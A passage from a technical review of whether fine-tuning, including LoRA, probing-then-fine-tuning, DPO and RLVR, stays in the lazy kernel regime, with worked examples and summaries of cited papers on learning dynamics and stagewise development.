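Each grows only through the other, and the strength of the coupling is 1 − μ, the part left to learn after pretraining. Both grow exponentially at a rate of (−1 + √(1 + 4(1 − μ)²))/2, which is 0.62 for μ = 0, 0.21 for μ = 0.5 and 0.0099 for μ = 0.9. With d = 1,000, the overlap has to grow about thirtyfold, which takes roughly 5.5, 16 and 340 units of time for these three values of μ. Full fine-tuning of the same model halves its remaining error in 0.7 units for any μ.

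The well-pretrained model also starts with a much smaller error (1% of the squared error at μ = 0.9), so a long plateau may not matter to someone who needs only a rough fit. Nwemadji and colleagues call this a trade-off between initial performance and how easily the adapter can improve on it.

A lazy adapter would fail in this example. If ω never moved, the adapter could change the output only along a random direction, which captures about 0.1% of the missing squared signal. The run has to rotate ω to succeed, which takes it out of the kernel regime. A rank-8 adapter in 768 dimensions would capture about 1% if its directions stayed fixed. It can still fit a small training set lazily in a layer with many outputs, but it needs to learn directions when there is enough data to determine the target.

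For non-linear outputs, Nwemadji and colleagues prove that the waiting time depends on both μ and the shape of the output function, and that for some combinations the adapter never escapes. Squaring the labels removes this obstacle. They also fine-tuned image transformers with LoRA, moving from handwritten characters to pictures of clothing and from photographs of objects to house numbers. Later pretraining checkpoints were more accurate on the original task but performed worse on the new one after fine-tuning. This supports the practical warning but tests the theory only loosely, because the theory predicts slower learning on a closely aligned task, while the experiments found worse final performance on tasks that look quite different.

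### When the output is curved as well

*Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (Dayi and Chen, 2024) studies a pretrained two-layer network with k neurons and a target network that has the same weights plus a rank-1 change ξcuᵀ, where c and u are unit vectors. Every neuron's input weights move along u, and c determines how far each neuron moves and with which sign. Dayi and Chen freeze c at a random guess and train only u, so the weight change contains no product of two trained factors, and any departure from the kernel regime must come from the network's curvature in its weights.

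ξ sets the size of that departure. As ξ goes to zero, the linearised model at θ0 becomes accurate and training is lazy. As ξ goes to infinity, the pretrained weights become irrelevant and the problem becomes learning a single neuron from scratch. Dayi and Chen choose ξ of order √k, which makes the change about as large as the pretrained weight matrix.

Even there, they prove that gradient descent finds u in a number of steps proportional to the input dimension times powers of k and the inverse error. The result holds with constant probability over the random start. Learning a single neuron from scratch can take far longer, depending on details of the activation function, and fine-tuning avoids this dependence. So low-rank fine-tuning can be efficient without being lazy, which weakens any argument that LoRA's practical success implies kernel behaviour.

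The assumptions are restrictive. The direction u must be perpendicular to everything the pretrained neurons respond to, so the new task uses only inputs that pretraining did not use. Dayi and Chen give an example where this condition fails and the problem has several best solutions. Zhang and colleagues call the setting unrealistic because only one vector is trained, whereas in practice both factors are trained and the rank is usually higher.

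### What adapters do to the weights

If real adapters preserve the kernel, they should learn nearly the same function as full fine-tuning, including on inputs unrelated to the task. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the weights that the two methods produce. They decomposed each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning into its singular vectors, which are the main directions along which it acts, and looked for directions in the fine-tuned matrix with no close match in the pretrained one. They call these intruder dimensions, and count a singular vector as one if its cosine similarity to every pretrained singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

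The comparison covered the ten strongest directions of each matrix in RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and in 7B LLaMA models, fine-tuned on mathematics, code or instructions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruder dimensions, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA produced them consistently in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. A LLaMA2-7B adapter of rank 2,048, trained on mathematics, had none and closely resembled full fine-tuning. This fits the random-projection argument that an adapter approaches full fine-tuning only at high rank.

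An intruder dimension may be a new combination of existing directions, since the definition does not require a direction that was absent before. The singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix already span the whole space, and an equal mixture of four of them has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. An intruder dimension does show that the weight change is concentrated enough to rank among the ten strongest directions of a pretrained matrix. One would expect the first-order expansion to fail for a change that large along one direction, but Shuttleworth and colleagues did not measure the linearisation gap or the kernel.

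Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruder dimensions gradually grow in strength and rotate during training, and that more training data produces more of them, up to a limit. Training only B, with A frozen at its random start, produces fewer. Freezing A makes the weight change linear in the trained weights, so the product of two trained factors apparently contributes to intruder dimensions but is not their only cause. They also found that the adapter's random initialisation seed does not affect the resulting structure.

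The two methods also produce different functions. The RoBERTa models reached equivalent accuracy on their tasks with either method, but the fully fine-tuned ones lost more of their original ability to predict text. For some choices of learning rate and α, though, the LoRA models lost more, at nearly the same task accuracy. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the intruder dimensions after training, the models recovered much of the lost ability, with only a small drop in task performance.

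If LoRA and full fine-tuning had both been lazy with nearly the same kernel, they would have changed the predictions on ordinary text by about the same amount. They forgot different amounts, so at least one of them was not lazy or their kernels differed. Low rank alone could explain the difference, since a lazy adapter of rank 16 has a noticeably different kernel from the full model. Training only B would help separate these explanations, because it keeps LoRA's initial kernel but removes the product of trained factors. If its outputs matched those of ordinary LoRA throughout training, the movement of A would not matter, and any remaining non-linearity would have to come from the network's curvature in its weights.

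## What makes fine-tuning leave the kernel regime?

Unlike an adapter, a fully fine-tuned network leaves the kernel regime only if its own gradients change. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that an earlier study of the kernel regime left open when fine-tuning falls within it. There is still no general answer, but theory and experiments point to several causes of leaving the regime.

### A new output head

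Classification without a prompt needs a new output layer, the head, which is randomly initialised. The rest of the network, the body, turns an input into a vector of activations, and the head turns that vector into scores. Linear probing trains only the head, while fine-tuning also trains the body.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) found that fine-tuning beats linear probing on test inputs similar to the training data but can do worse on very different ones. The paper calls the cause feature distortion, where "features" means the body's activations. Fine-tuning changes the activations of the training inputs more than those of other inputs, so the head fits activations that the other inputs do not have. This happens even at an infinitesimally small learning rate.

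Fine-tuning can leave the kernel regime even when the pretrained features are already ideal, as a network with one activation shows. Let f = v(b·x), where pretraining has set b to (1, 1), so that the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an activation of 1. The new task needs an output of 1 on both inputs, but only the first is available for training. Linear probing finds the right head, v = 1. If fine-tuning starts from v = 0.1, it fits the first input with v = 0.79 and a first entry of b of 1.27. The second entry of b never receives a gradient, so the output on the second input is only 0.79. The kernel value of the first input with itself rises from 1.01 to 2.23, so the run has left the kernel regime.

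Kumar and colleagues propose training the head first and then the whole network, which improved accuracy on both kinds of test input. In the example, training the head alone already finds v = 1, so fine-tuning changes nothing further.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, explain the remedy by splitting the empirical NTK into two parts. Write the scores as Vφ(x) plus a constant, where V is the head's weight matrix and φ(x) the activations, and let J(x) be the derivative of φ(x) with respect to the body's weights. Then the kernel is the sum of

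P(x, x′) = (⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ + 1) · I and F(x, x′) = V J(x) J(x′)ᵀ Vᵀ

P comes from training the head and F from training the body. The head's weights appear twice in F but only once in the change a gradient step makes to the activations. So if the head is ten times larger, the activations need to change only a tenth as much to produce the same change in scores through F. Chizat and colleagues made networks lazy by scaling up their output, and a large head makes the body lazy in the same way.

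Probing first helps because it leaves smaller errors for fine-tuning to correct and enlarges the head. The head grows because larger scores keep lowering the usual classification loss. The table gives Tomihari and Sato's measurements of the head's size after training and how far the activations moved from their pretrained values, for RoBERTa-base on two language-inference tasks, RTE and CB.

| Method | Head size, CB | Activation change, CB | Head size, RTE | Activation change, RTE |
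|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 22.1 | 0.78 | 21.6 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 24.8 | 12.0 | 31.0 | 4.7 |
| LoRA | 1.43 | 19.2 | 1.21 | 10.6 |
| Probing, then LoRA | 24.9 | 9.1 | 31.0 | 4.6 |

To separate the effect of the head's size from that of its accuracy, they also rescaled the head just before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the activations. One side effect is overconfidence. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64% after probing and fine-tuning, compared with 53% after fine-tuning alone. Dividing all scores by a constant chosen on validation data reduced the 64% gap to 14%.

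The theory behind these results assumes the kernel regime and a single pass of gradient descent, which Tomihari and Sato name as their main limitation. But their measurements suggest that ordinary fine-tuning with a random head was not lazy. On CB, the cosine similarity between the activations of different examples fell from 0.997 to 0.336, so P, the part of the kernel made up of inner products between activations, changed a great deal. With probing first, the similarity fell only to 0.804 on CB and 0.942 on RTE.

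### A larger learning rate

The kernel account describes training with very small steps. With squared error, gradient descent on a linearised model converges only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the kernel. Above that limit, the linearised model's error grows, but a real network can still converge because its kernel can change.

The two-weight network f = ab illustrates this. It starts at a = 20 and b = 5, so its output is 100 and its kernel a² + b² is 425. The target is 101, and the limit on the learning rate is 0.0047. At a learning rate well below that limit, the output settles at 101 and the kernel rises only to about 426, so the run is lazy.

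At a learning rate of 0.007, the linearised model's error nearly doubles at each step, with alternating sign. The real network's error also grows for eight steps, until the output is 147 away from the target. But these large swings also shrink the difference between the two weights, which small steps would have preserved. Four steps later the error is below 1, and the network's output settles at 101, with both weights near 10 and a kernel of 202. Both runs have the same starting point and target, so the learning rate alone determined whether training was lazy.

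Developers usually choose the learning rate by validation score, without regard to linearity, which may be why Malladi and colleagues' AG News run was not linear. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) warns that for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, extended training at large learning rates can leave the lazy regime and overfit small datasets. Its method fine-tunes the model only slightly on people's preferences, then multiplies the resulting change in the model's output by a constant when generating images. If the slight fine-tuning is lazy, this amounts to kernel regression with the original model's kernel, which the paper uses to explain why the method beats longer preference training.

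### More data or longer training

The effect of dataset size depends on how varied the examples are. For a linearised model with kernel matrix K and initial errors e, the shortest weight change that fits every example has a squared length of eᵀK⁻¹e. If every example has the same error and their gradients are unrelated and equally long, fitting 100 examples requires moving the weights ten times as far as fitting one. If the 100 examples are instead near-copies of each other, the weights need to move hardly any further than for one. On several tasks, Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel changed more on average with 64 examples per class than with 16, which fits this account.

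The effect of longer training depends on the loss. With squared error, the weights stop moving once the model fits its data. The usual classification loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep moving. For a single example with gradient g, let m be the margin by which the right answer's score beats the alternative, and suppose it starts at zero. In the linearised model, dm/dt = ‖g‖²/(1 + eᵐ), so

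eᵐ + m = ‖g‖²t + 1

For large t the margin is about log(‖g‖²t), so training a thousand times longer adds only about 7 to it. Fine-tuning on a task the model already solves therefore moves the parameters away from θ0 slowly. Examples the model has not yet fitted, including mislabelled ones, keep producing much larger gradients.

Some methods for choosing training data use the early part of a run to predict the rest. *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on reasoning steps written by larger models, and picks the solutions the small model should learn from fastest. It scores them by ρ, the squared length of the loss gradient divided by the loss, which is the rate at which the loss shrinks. Because the method measures ρ only at the start, it needs ρ to stay above some fixed fraction of its starting value throughout training. Yu and colleagues justify this assumption by the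 lazy behaviour that they say researchers often observe in supervised fine-tuning.

The condition is much weaker than laziness. With squared error and one output, ρ is twice the kernel, so a run whose kernel grows a hundredfold easily satisfies it. LARK chose better training data than competing methods on several models, which is evidence that ρ does not collapse during training, but little evidence about whether the kernel stays fixed.

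### A task far from pretraining

One can measure how well a task suits the pretrained kernel by comparing the kernel matrix K with the vector of targets y:

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ · ‖y‖²)

If the kernel has two modes with eigenvalues 100 and 1, a target along the strong mode scores almost 1 and a target along the weak mode scores 0.01. Lazy training fits the weak target a hundred times more slowly and has to move the weights ten times as far to correct the same error.

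Solving a distant task requires a large weight change, which is likely to take the run out of the kernel regime. But the gradient towards the solution is weak, so a short run may barely begin that change, in which case it stays lazy and fails to learn the task.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Their first experiment used a small model that recognises handwritten digits, pretrained on data in which some digits were much more common than others. They then fine-tuned the model with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise.

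When the pretraining data was more skewed, the kernel suited the rare digits less well, the model needed more steps to reach perfect training accuracy on them, and fine-tuning changed fewer weights. Training on the rare digits at first raised the share of test images that the model got right at least once in several attempts. Later this share fell because the model was forgetting the common digits. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model starts in the lazy regime and needs prolonged training to leave it.

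The delay fits that account but does not prove it, because a fixed kernel also learns its weak modes late. Reward-based training adds a further delay because hard examples produce almost no reward gradient, whatever the kernel. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, the gradient of expected reward with respect to that answer's logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.01. In supervised training, the corresponding gradient of the log-likelihood is 1 − p, or 0.99 at p = 0.01.

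### The state in which pretraining left the weights

Two models can compute the same function at the start of fine-tuning and still differ in how lazily they train, because the same product can come from different factors. Anguita and colleagues work this out for their diagonal linear networks, in which every input dimension has a hidden weight w and an output weight v and contributes with a coefficient of wv. (A second pair of weights, subtracted from the first, lets the coefficient start at zero.) They vary three settings:

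- the absolute scale c, which is w² + v² at the start of pretraining;
- the balance λ = (w² − v²)/(w² + v²), which runs from −1, when all the initial weight is in the output layer, to 1, when all of it is in the hidden layer;
- the size γ to which they reset the output weights before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning keeps the hidden weights from pretraining. For a dimension with pretrained coefficient β_pre, their equations lead to a single number that governs how it will train:

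C = c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_pre/c)²)) + γ²

Among all solutions that fit the new data, fine-tuning finds the one that minimises the sum over dimensions of (C/2)·φ(β/C), where β is the new coefficient and φ(u) = 1 − √(1 + u²) + u·arcsinh(u). When |β| is small compared with C, each term is about β²/(4C), a quadratic penalty like that of a lazy run. When |β| is much larger than C, the penalty is nearly proportional to |β|, which favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. The ratio β/C also controls kernel drift, because each dimension's kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + (β/C)²) as its coefficient goes from 0 to β.

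The table applies these formulas to a coefficient that must reach 1, with c = 0.001 and γ = 0. A "used" dimension had a pretrained coefficient of 1, and a "new" dimension had a pretrained coefficient of 0. The two middle columns describe the used dimension.

| Balance λ | Kernel growth, used dimension | Rise in cost if the new coefficient is 1% larger | Fall in cost if the pretrained coefficient is 1% larger | Kernel growth, new dimension |
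|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.96% | 0.96% | 250 times |
| 0 | 1.4 times | 1.89% | 0.89% | 500 times |
| −0.9 | 10 times | 1.43% | 0.43% | 5,000 times |

In the first two rows, the run is close to lazy on dimensions that pretraining used and far from lazy on new ones, so a single label for the whole run would hide this difference.

The table also shows the trade-off between depending on pretraining and learning features. In the third column, a rise of 2% means a quadratic cost, with no preference for sparse solutions, and a rise of 1% means the strongest preference for them. In the fourth column, 1% means the strongest possible dependence on pretraining and 0% means none. The third column exceeds the fourth by one percentage point in every row. Anguita and colleagues prove that this difference is always between one and two points, so a network cannot have both the strongest preference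 for sparse solutions and the strongest dependence on pretraining.

In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) had found the special case where the difference is exactly one, which they called a conservation law. Anguita and colleagues show that this case covers pretraining from very small, balanced weights, with the output weights reset to zero.

The three settings lead to four fine-tuning regimes:

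- **Lazy, ignoring pretraining.** If c or γ is very large, C is large for every dimension, whatever pretraining learned.
- **Lazy, reusing pretraining.** If c and γ are small and λ is close to 1, C is about twice the pretrained coefficient.
- **Feature learning, ignoring pretraining.** If λ is close to −1 and γ is zero, C is close to zero everywhere. Pretraining has stored most of what it learned in the output weights, and the reset discards them.
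- **Feature learning, reusing pretraining.** Between these extremes, fine-tuning prefers the pretrained dimensions but can still select a few of them. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection.

The effect of γ qualifies the finding on head size. A large head makes fine-tuning lazier, but in these networks it also erases the benefit of pretraining if it has not been fitted to the task. Probing both enlarges the head and fits it to the task.

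The best regime for generalisation depends on the new task. Reusing pretrained features helps when the new task shares dimensions with the old one, but if it uses entirely different dimensions, the network should depend on pretraining as little as possible. If pretraining had too little data for the network to learn the old task accurately, a negative λ can help even when both tasks use the same dimensions, because fine-tuning can then correct the features. Anguita and colleagues derived these error curves with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and checked them by training the networks directly.

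#### Checks on larger networks

In the ResNet experiments on CIFAR-100, where smaller early layers helped, scaling up all the initial weights made fine-tuning generalise worse, and shrinking the output layer before fine-tuning helped at intermediate numbers of examples. Smaller early layers still helped with a 60/40 split of the classes, with Adam (though slightly less), and when fine-tuning used SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs that is less similar to the pretraining data.

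Anguita and colleagues also looked for signs of the regime that combines feature learning with reuse. As the theory predicts, the activations in the last ResNet layer occupied fewer dimensions after fine-tuning than before, and the pretrained network already used nearly all of those dimensions.

They tested transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic with remainders. They pretrained a one-layer transformer for a million steps to add and multiply modulo 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned it on those three moduli, three new ones that shared prime factors with them, and three that shared none. Over 25 random seeds, a smaller initial embedding layer generally gave a lower validation error, and the moduli with only new prime factors were clearly harder.

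These checks support the predictions about generalisation, but they do not measure kernel drift, and the networks are small. Developers who fine-tune a released language model cannot change how it was initialised, but they could rescale its weights before fine-tuning. Lippl and Lindsey found that this improved performance when it produced signs of nested feature selection.

#### Separate settings for the two tasks

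*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* controls laziness by dividing the network's output by a constant, γ₁ during pretraining and γ₂ during training on the second task. A small constant makes that phase lazy. The paper uses "fine-tuning" only for the limit in which γ₂ goes to zero, so its fine-tuning results assume lazy training.

In the linear case with unlimited pretraining data, pretraining strengthens the kernel along the pretraining target by an amount χ, which grows with γ₁. Let ν be the number of fine-tuning examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let a be the alignment between the two targets, from 0 to 1. The error after fine-tuning is then

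(1 − ν) · [1 − a²(2r − r²)], where r = χν/(1 + χν)

Without pretraining, the error is 1 − ν. With ν = 0.5 and χ = 10, pretraining reduces it from 0.5 to 0.014 if the targets are identical and to 0.38 if a = 0.5, but doesn't reduce it if a = 0. A frozen kernel therefore works very well when the second task is closely related to the first, but doesn't help when the tasks are unrelated. When pretraining data is limited, feature learning on the second task often works better.

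### What it costs to train the linearised model

Training the linearised model shows how much performance a run would lose by staying in the kernel regime. When Chizat and colleagues trained image classifiers from random weights, the linearised models performed much worse.

Linearising a network can hurt performance much less when training starts from pretrained weights, but this depends on how one trains. *LQF* (2020), short for linear quadratic fine-tuning, compared several methods on image datasets with broad categories. Linearising the pretrained network alone did only slightly better than retraining the last layer, and was usually far behind ordinary fine-tuning. With a quadratic loss and other changes to the setup, the linearised network performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on all of these datasets. The same changes also helped when only the last layer was trained, so part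 of the original gap came from the training setup and not from linearity.

The closest measurement for language models is the kernel regression of Malladi and colleagues, which scored a few points below fine-tuning on average and much further below it on TREC. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues cite another study in which linearised models did better than their non-linear counterparts, so the gap varies in direction as well as size.

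Linear training can also have advantages. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) studies task vectors, which are the weight changes from fine-tuning on single tasks. Adding several to one model is meant to give it all the skills, and subtracting one is meant to remove a skill. For two task vectors τ₁ and τ₂, a second-order expansion of the output contains the term τ₁ᵀHτ₂, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This term makes the skills interfere in a way that neither fine-tuning run could account for. In a linearised model, the term is zero.

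Models trained in linearised form were up to 5.8 points more accurate when the researchers added task vectors. When they subtracted one, the models forgot up to 13.1 points more of the unwanted task, with similar accuracy on a control task. Weights from ordinary fine-tuning perform worse when put into the linearised model, because they were optimised for a different function.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

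Most measurements of laziness concern supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers and on rewards. Some kernel analyses of these methods assume laziness, and others test it.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) assumes the kernel regime. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to make it more likely to give the preferred one. For each pair, a margin measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred response. In the kernel regime this margin is linear in the weights, so DPO becomes logistic regression with one feature vector Φ per pair, which is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus the gradient of the other's.

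Two kinds of sparsity then follow. A known result on logistic regression implies that the direction of the weight change converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin, and only the hardest pairs determine that direction. When the two responses in a pair begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, so Φ may have few large entries.

Sasaki and Sato's experiments test these predictions, but not the linearisation behind them. In models with 124 million to 9 billion weights, over 90% of the entries of Φ were close to zero. In GPT-2, the most influential 10% of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total influence on training early on and 40 to 44% after 1,000 epochs. But any network trained with this loss gives less weight to pairs it already ranks correctly, so this concentration does not show that training was lazy.

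In this theory, the direction of the weight change converges only as training time goes to infinity, while its size grows without limit, though only logarithmically. Given enough time, a real network would therefore leave the neighbourhood of θ0 where the linearisation holds.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, expands the change in the model's log-probabilities over one training step and recomputes the kernel at every step. This expansion holds for any smooth network if the steps are small, even if the kernel changes a lot over the whole run. The analysis therefore doesn't assume that training is lazy, and Tomihari doesn't measure whether it is.

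Tomihari splits the kernel into the same two parts as in the work on probing. The activation part multiplies each token's update by the inner product of two activation vectors. The average cosine similarity between activations of different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the inner product is positive, a rewarded sample raises the scores of the tokens it contains more than that of any other token, even in unrelated contexts. Because the model generated those tokens itself, this part of the update tends to make it more confident in what it already does. In experiments with Pythia-2.8B, the model's distribution over the first token became steadily more concentrated during reinforcement learning, and its outputs became less varied.

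Tomihari also tried training the output layer first, as in probing. The reward rose faster once the whole model was training, but the activations changed about as much as in standard reinforcement learning, and the output layer hardly grew. The mechanism that preserves features in supervised fine-tuning therefore does not seem to operate here. These results compare two training methods, so they do not show how far either moved the model from θ0.

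Nguyen and colleagues tested for laziness in language models that they trained with RLVR to solve reasoning problems. They measured the linearisation gap at the trained weights as a KL divergence between next-token probabilities. They also measured how far the internal features had drifted. They report that the linearisation often approximates the trained models well and that the features drift very little.

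This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning on language models can be lazy. But the gap has to be compared with how much training changed the outputs. RLVR may change them little if it mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. The supervised runs that Nguyen and colleagues use for comparison may change the outputs more, so a larger gap there doesn't necessarily mean that the network is more curved along the path those runs take.

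Nguyen and colleagues use their result to explain a disagreement about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. In their experiments on mixtures of easy and hard problems, rewards rose mainly on the easy ones. Hard problems gave modest overall gains but did the most to extend what the model could solve. Prolonged training on them also caused forgetting on easy problems. They suggest that where the base model is weak, long training can leave the lazy regime and add new abilities, because there is little to forget. In mathematics and code, where the base model is strong, forgetting can hide the same gains.

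## Why would lazy fine-tuning show few or no stages?

If the kernel stays fixed, nothing in the model can speed up learning partway through a run. We can make this intuition exact for the training loss, and so work out which loss curves would be evidence against laziness. But some common ways of training and measuring a model produce jumps even when the model is exactly linear.

### Why the loss falls fastest at the start

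In a lazy run with squared loss and very small steps, the error along mode i decays as cᵢ exp(−ηλᵢt), where cᵢ is its initial value, λᵢ the mode's eigenvalue and η the learning rate. The training loss is therefore

L(t) = ½ Σᵢ cᵢ² exp(−2ηλᵢt)

Every term in the loss falls fastest at the start and more slowly afterwards, so the loss does too. It can't stay level for a while and then drop. If the loss hardly moves at the start, the remaining error lies in weak modes, and the loss will keep falling slowly.

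The same holds on a plot with a logarithmic loss axis. The relative rate at which the loss shrinks is an average of the values 2ηλᵢ, weighted by each mode's share of the remaining loss. Modes with larger eigenvalues decay faster, so the weight shifts towards the slower modes and the relative rate never rises. For example, with η = 1 and two modes that have eigenvalues of 10 and 1 and equal shares of the initial loss, the loss first halves after 0.09 units of time, and the next two halvings take 0.26 and 0.35.

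Language models usually train with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which doesn't give pure exponentials. The conclusion survives because cross-entropy is convex in the logits, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The logits of a linearised model are linear in its weights, so the loss is convex in the weights as well. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

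dL/dt = −‖∇L‖²  and  d²L/dt² = 2 ∇LᵀH∇L ≥ 0

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex. The slope of the loss curve therefore only gets flatter. The kernel-regime version of direct preference optimization that Sasaki and Sato analyse is logistic regression, so the argument covers it too.

Real training takes finite steps. Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani (2025), in *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, study gradient descent with a constant step size on convex losses whose gradient changes by at most M per unit of weight change. They prove that with a step size of up to 1.75/M, each step lowers the loss by no more than the previous one did. Between 1.75/M and 2/M, the loss still falls at every step, but the drops can grow. Their counterexample is a parabola that turns into a straight line on one side, with M = 1. At a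 step size of 1.9, the loss goes from 1.62 to 1.12 and then to 0.04, so the second drop is more than twice the first. For squared loss, the drops can't grow at any step size below 2/M, because the error in each mode shrinks by a fixed factor per step.

### How a growing kernel produces a plateau

In the two-weight network f = ab with equal weights, the kernel is 2f. The output moves at a speed equal to the kernel times the error:

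df/dt = 2f(y − f)

Here y is the target. When f is small, the network learns slowly, but learning enlarges the kernel, which speeds up further learning. The table compares a network that starts at f = 0.001 and has a target of 1 with a linear model that has a fixed kernel and takes the same time to reach half the target.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of f = ab | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
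| Output with a fixed kernel of 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Both reach half the target at t ≈ 3.45, but the network does most of its learning between t = 2 and t = 4, as its kernel grows from 0.002 to 2 over the run. If the kernel had stayed at 0.002, the output would have taken about 346 units of time to get halfway, with no sudden rise. The run from 100 to 101 follows the same equation, but its curve is almost perfectly exponential because its kernel barely grows.

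The learning curve depends on more than the starting output. Weights of 3 and 0.00033 also multiply to 0.001, but the kernel then starts at 9, and the output gets halfway in 0.077 units of time without a plateau. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve the corresponding problem exactly for networks with two weight matrices and no non-linearity. Changing the relative scale of the two matrices at a fixed overall scale can produce learning curves ranging from exponential to sigmoidal.

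Networks with many modes can go through several plateaus. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the f = ab equation for each mode of the correlation between a linear network's inputs and targets, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that line up with the modes. If a mode has strength s and the network starts with a small strength u₀ along it, learning half of it takes about ln(s/u₀)/(2s). With u₀ = 10⁻⁶, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at t = 2.5 and a mode of strength 1 at t = 6.9. The stronger mode is 90% learned by t = 2.9, and the weaker one is only 10% learned at t = 5.8, so the loss hardly changes in between. A smaller u₀ lengthens the wait but leaves the time from 10% to 90% unchanged, so the transitions look more abrupt.

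These stages come entirely from multiplying two trained matrices. A network with a single weight matrix can represent the same functions, but on the same data it learns every mode at the same exponential rate and is halfway through learning each one at t = 0.69. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, networks with small random weights followed the formula closely, even though those weights didn't meet its assumption about the starting weights. A network with a non-linear activation function behaved similarly, though Saxe and colleagues expect this to depend on the task. Low-rank adapters also multiply two trained matrices, and the alignment phase that Xu and colleagues describe is a plateau of this kind.

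### Counting the directions that affect the loss

Singular learning theory offers a test for stages that doesn't require a visible drop in the loss. It applies to models in which many different weights give the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local learning coefficient from the volume of weights around a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks like a power of ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and the exponent is the coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for the loss w₁² + w₂² and ¼ for w₁²w₂⁴, because the weights can move much further in the second case without raising the loss.

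For a linear model with squared loss, the loss curves upwards in r directions, where r is the rank of the matrix of training gradients, and is flat in all the others. Each curved direction allows a range of movement proportional to √ε, so the volume scales as ε^(r/2) and the coefficient is r/2. The linearised model's gradients never change, so r is constant. A coefficient that rises in steps therefore counts against laziness, even if the loss curve is smooth.

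Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, use the same calculation to prove that the coefficient at any local minimum is at least half the rank of the loss's second-derivative matrix. They also show that the coefficient varies between solutions in non-linear models. In one example, the product of a 10 × 2 and a 2 × 3 matrix has to reproduce a rank-one target. Three pairs of matrices do this perfectly and so compute the same function, but their coefficients are 7, 10.5 and 7.

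*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives an example of a step. Its network represents six features in two dimensions. When it moves from a solution that arranges five of them in a pentagon to one that arranges all six in a hexagon, the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048 and the coefficient rises from 7 to 8.5. The coefficient rises because the hexagon fixes three more parameters, each of which adds ½. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the estimated coefficient as transformers trained on text and on synthetic regression problems, and found distinct developmental stages.

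Flat directions alone do not produce stages. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) contrasts regular models, which settle smoothly around a single solution, with singular models, which can pass through abrupt transitions. A linearised language model is singular because it has far more weights than examples, which gives it a huge number of flat directions. But it has the same number at every setting of its weights, so it has no more complex solution to jump to.

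Measuring the coefficient during a run is harder, because the definition assumes a local minimum and most checkpoints are not at one. Lau and colleagues estimate it by randomly perturbing the weights around a checkpoint, while a pull of strength γ holds them nearby, and recording how much the loss rises on average. For an exactly linear model with squared loss, the average can be calculated by hand. At a minimum, the estimate is

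½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

where n is the number of examples, β is 1/log n and μᵢ is the loss's curvature in direction i. It counts only directions whose curvature is large relative to γ, but their number stays the same throughout training. Before the run reaches a minimum, the perturbed weights also drift downhill, which lowers the estimate and can even make it negative. This reduction is itself a sum of decaying exponentials, so the estimate rises during training even though the model is perfectly linear, and it rises fastest at the start. Only a rise that follows a plateau counts against laziness.

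With cross-entropy, the curvature also changes. For two possible answers, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident. The estimate for a linear model can therefore drift down late in training.

### Jumps in a model that stays linear

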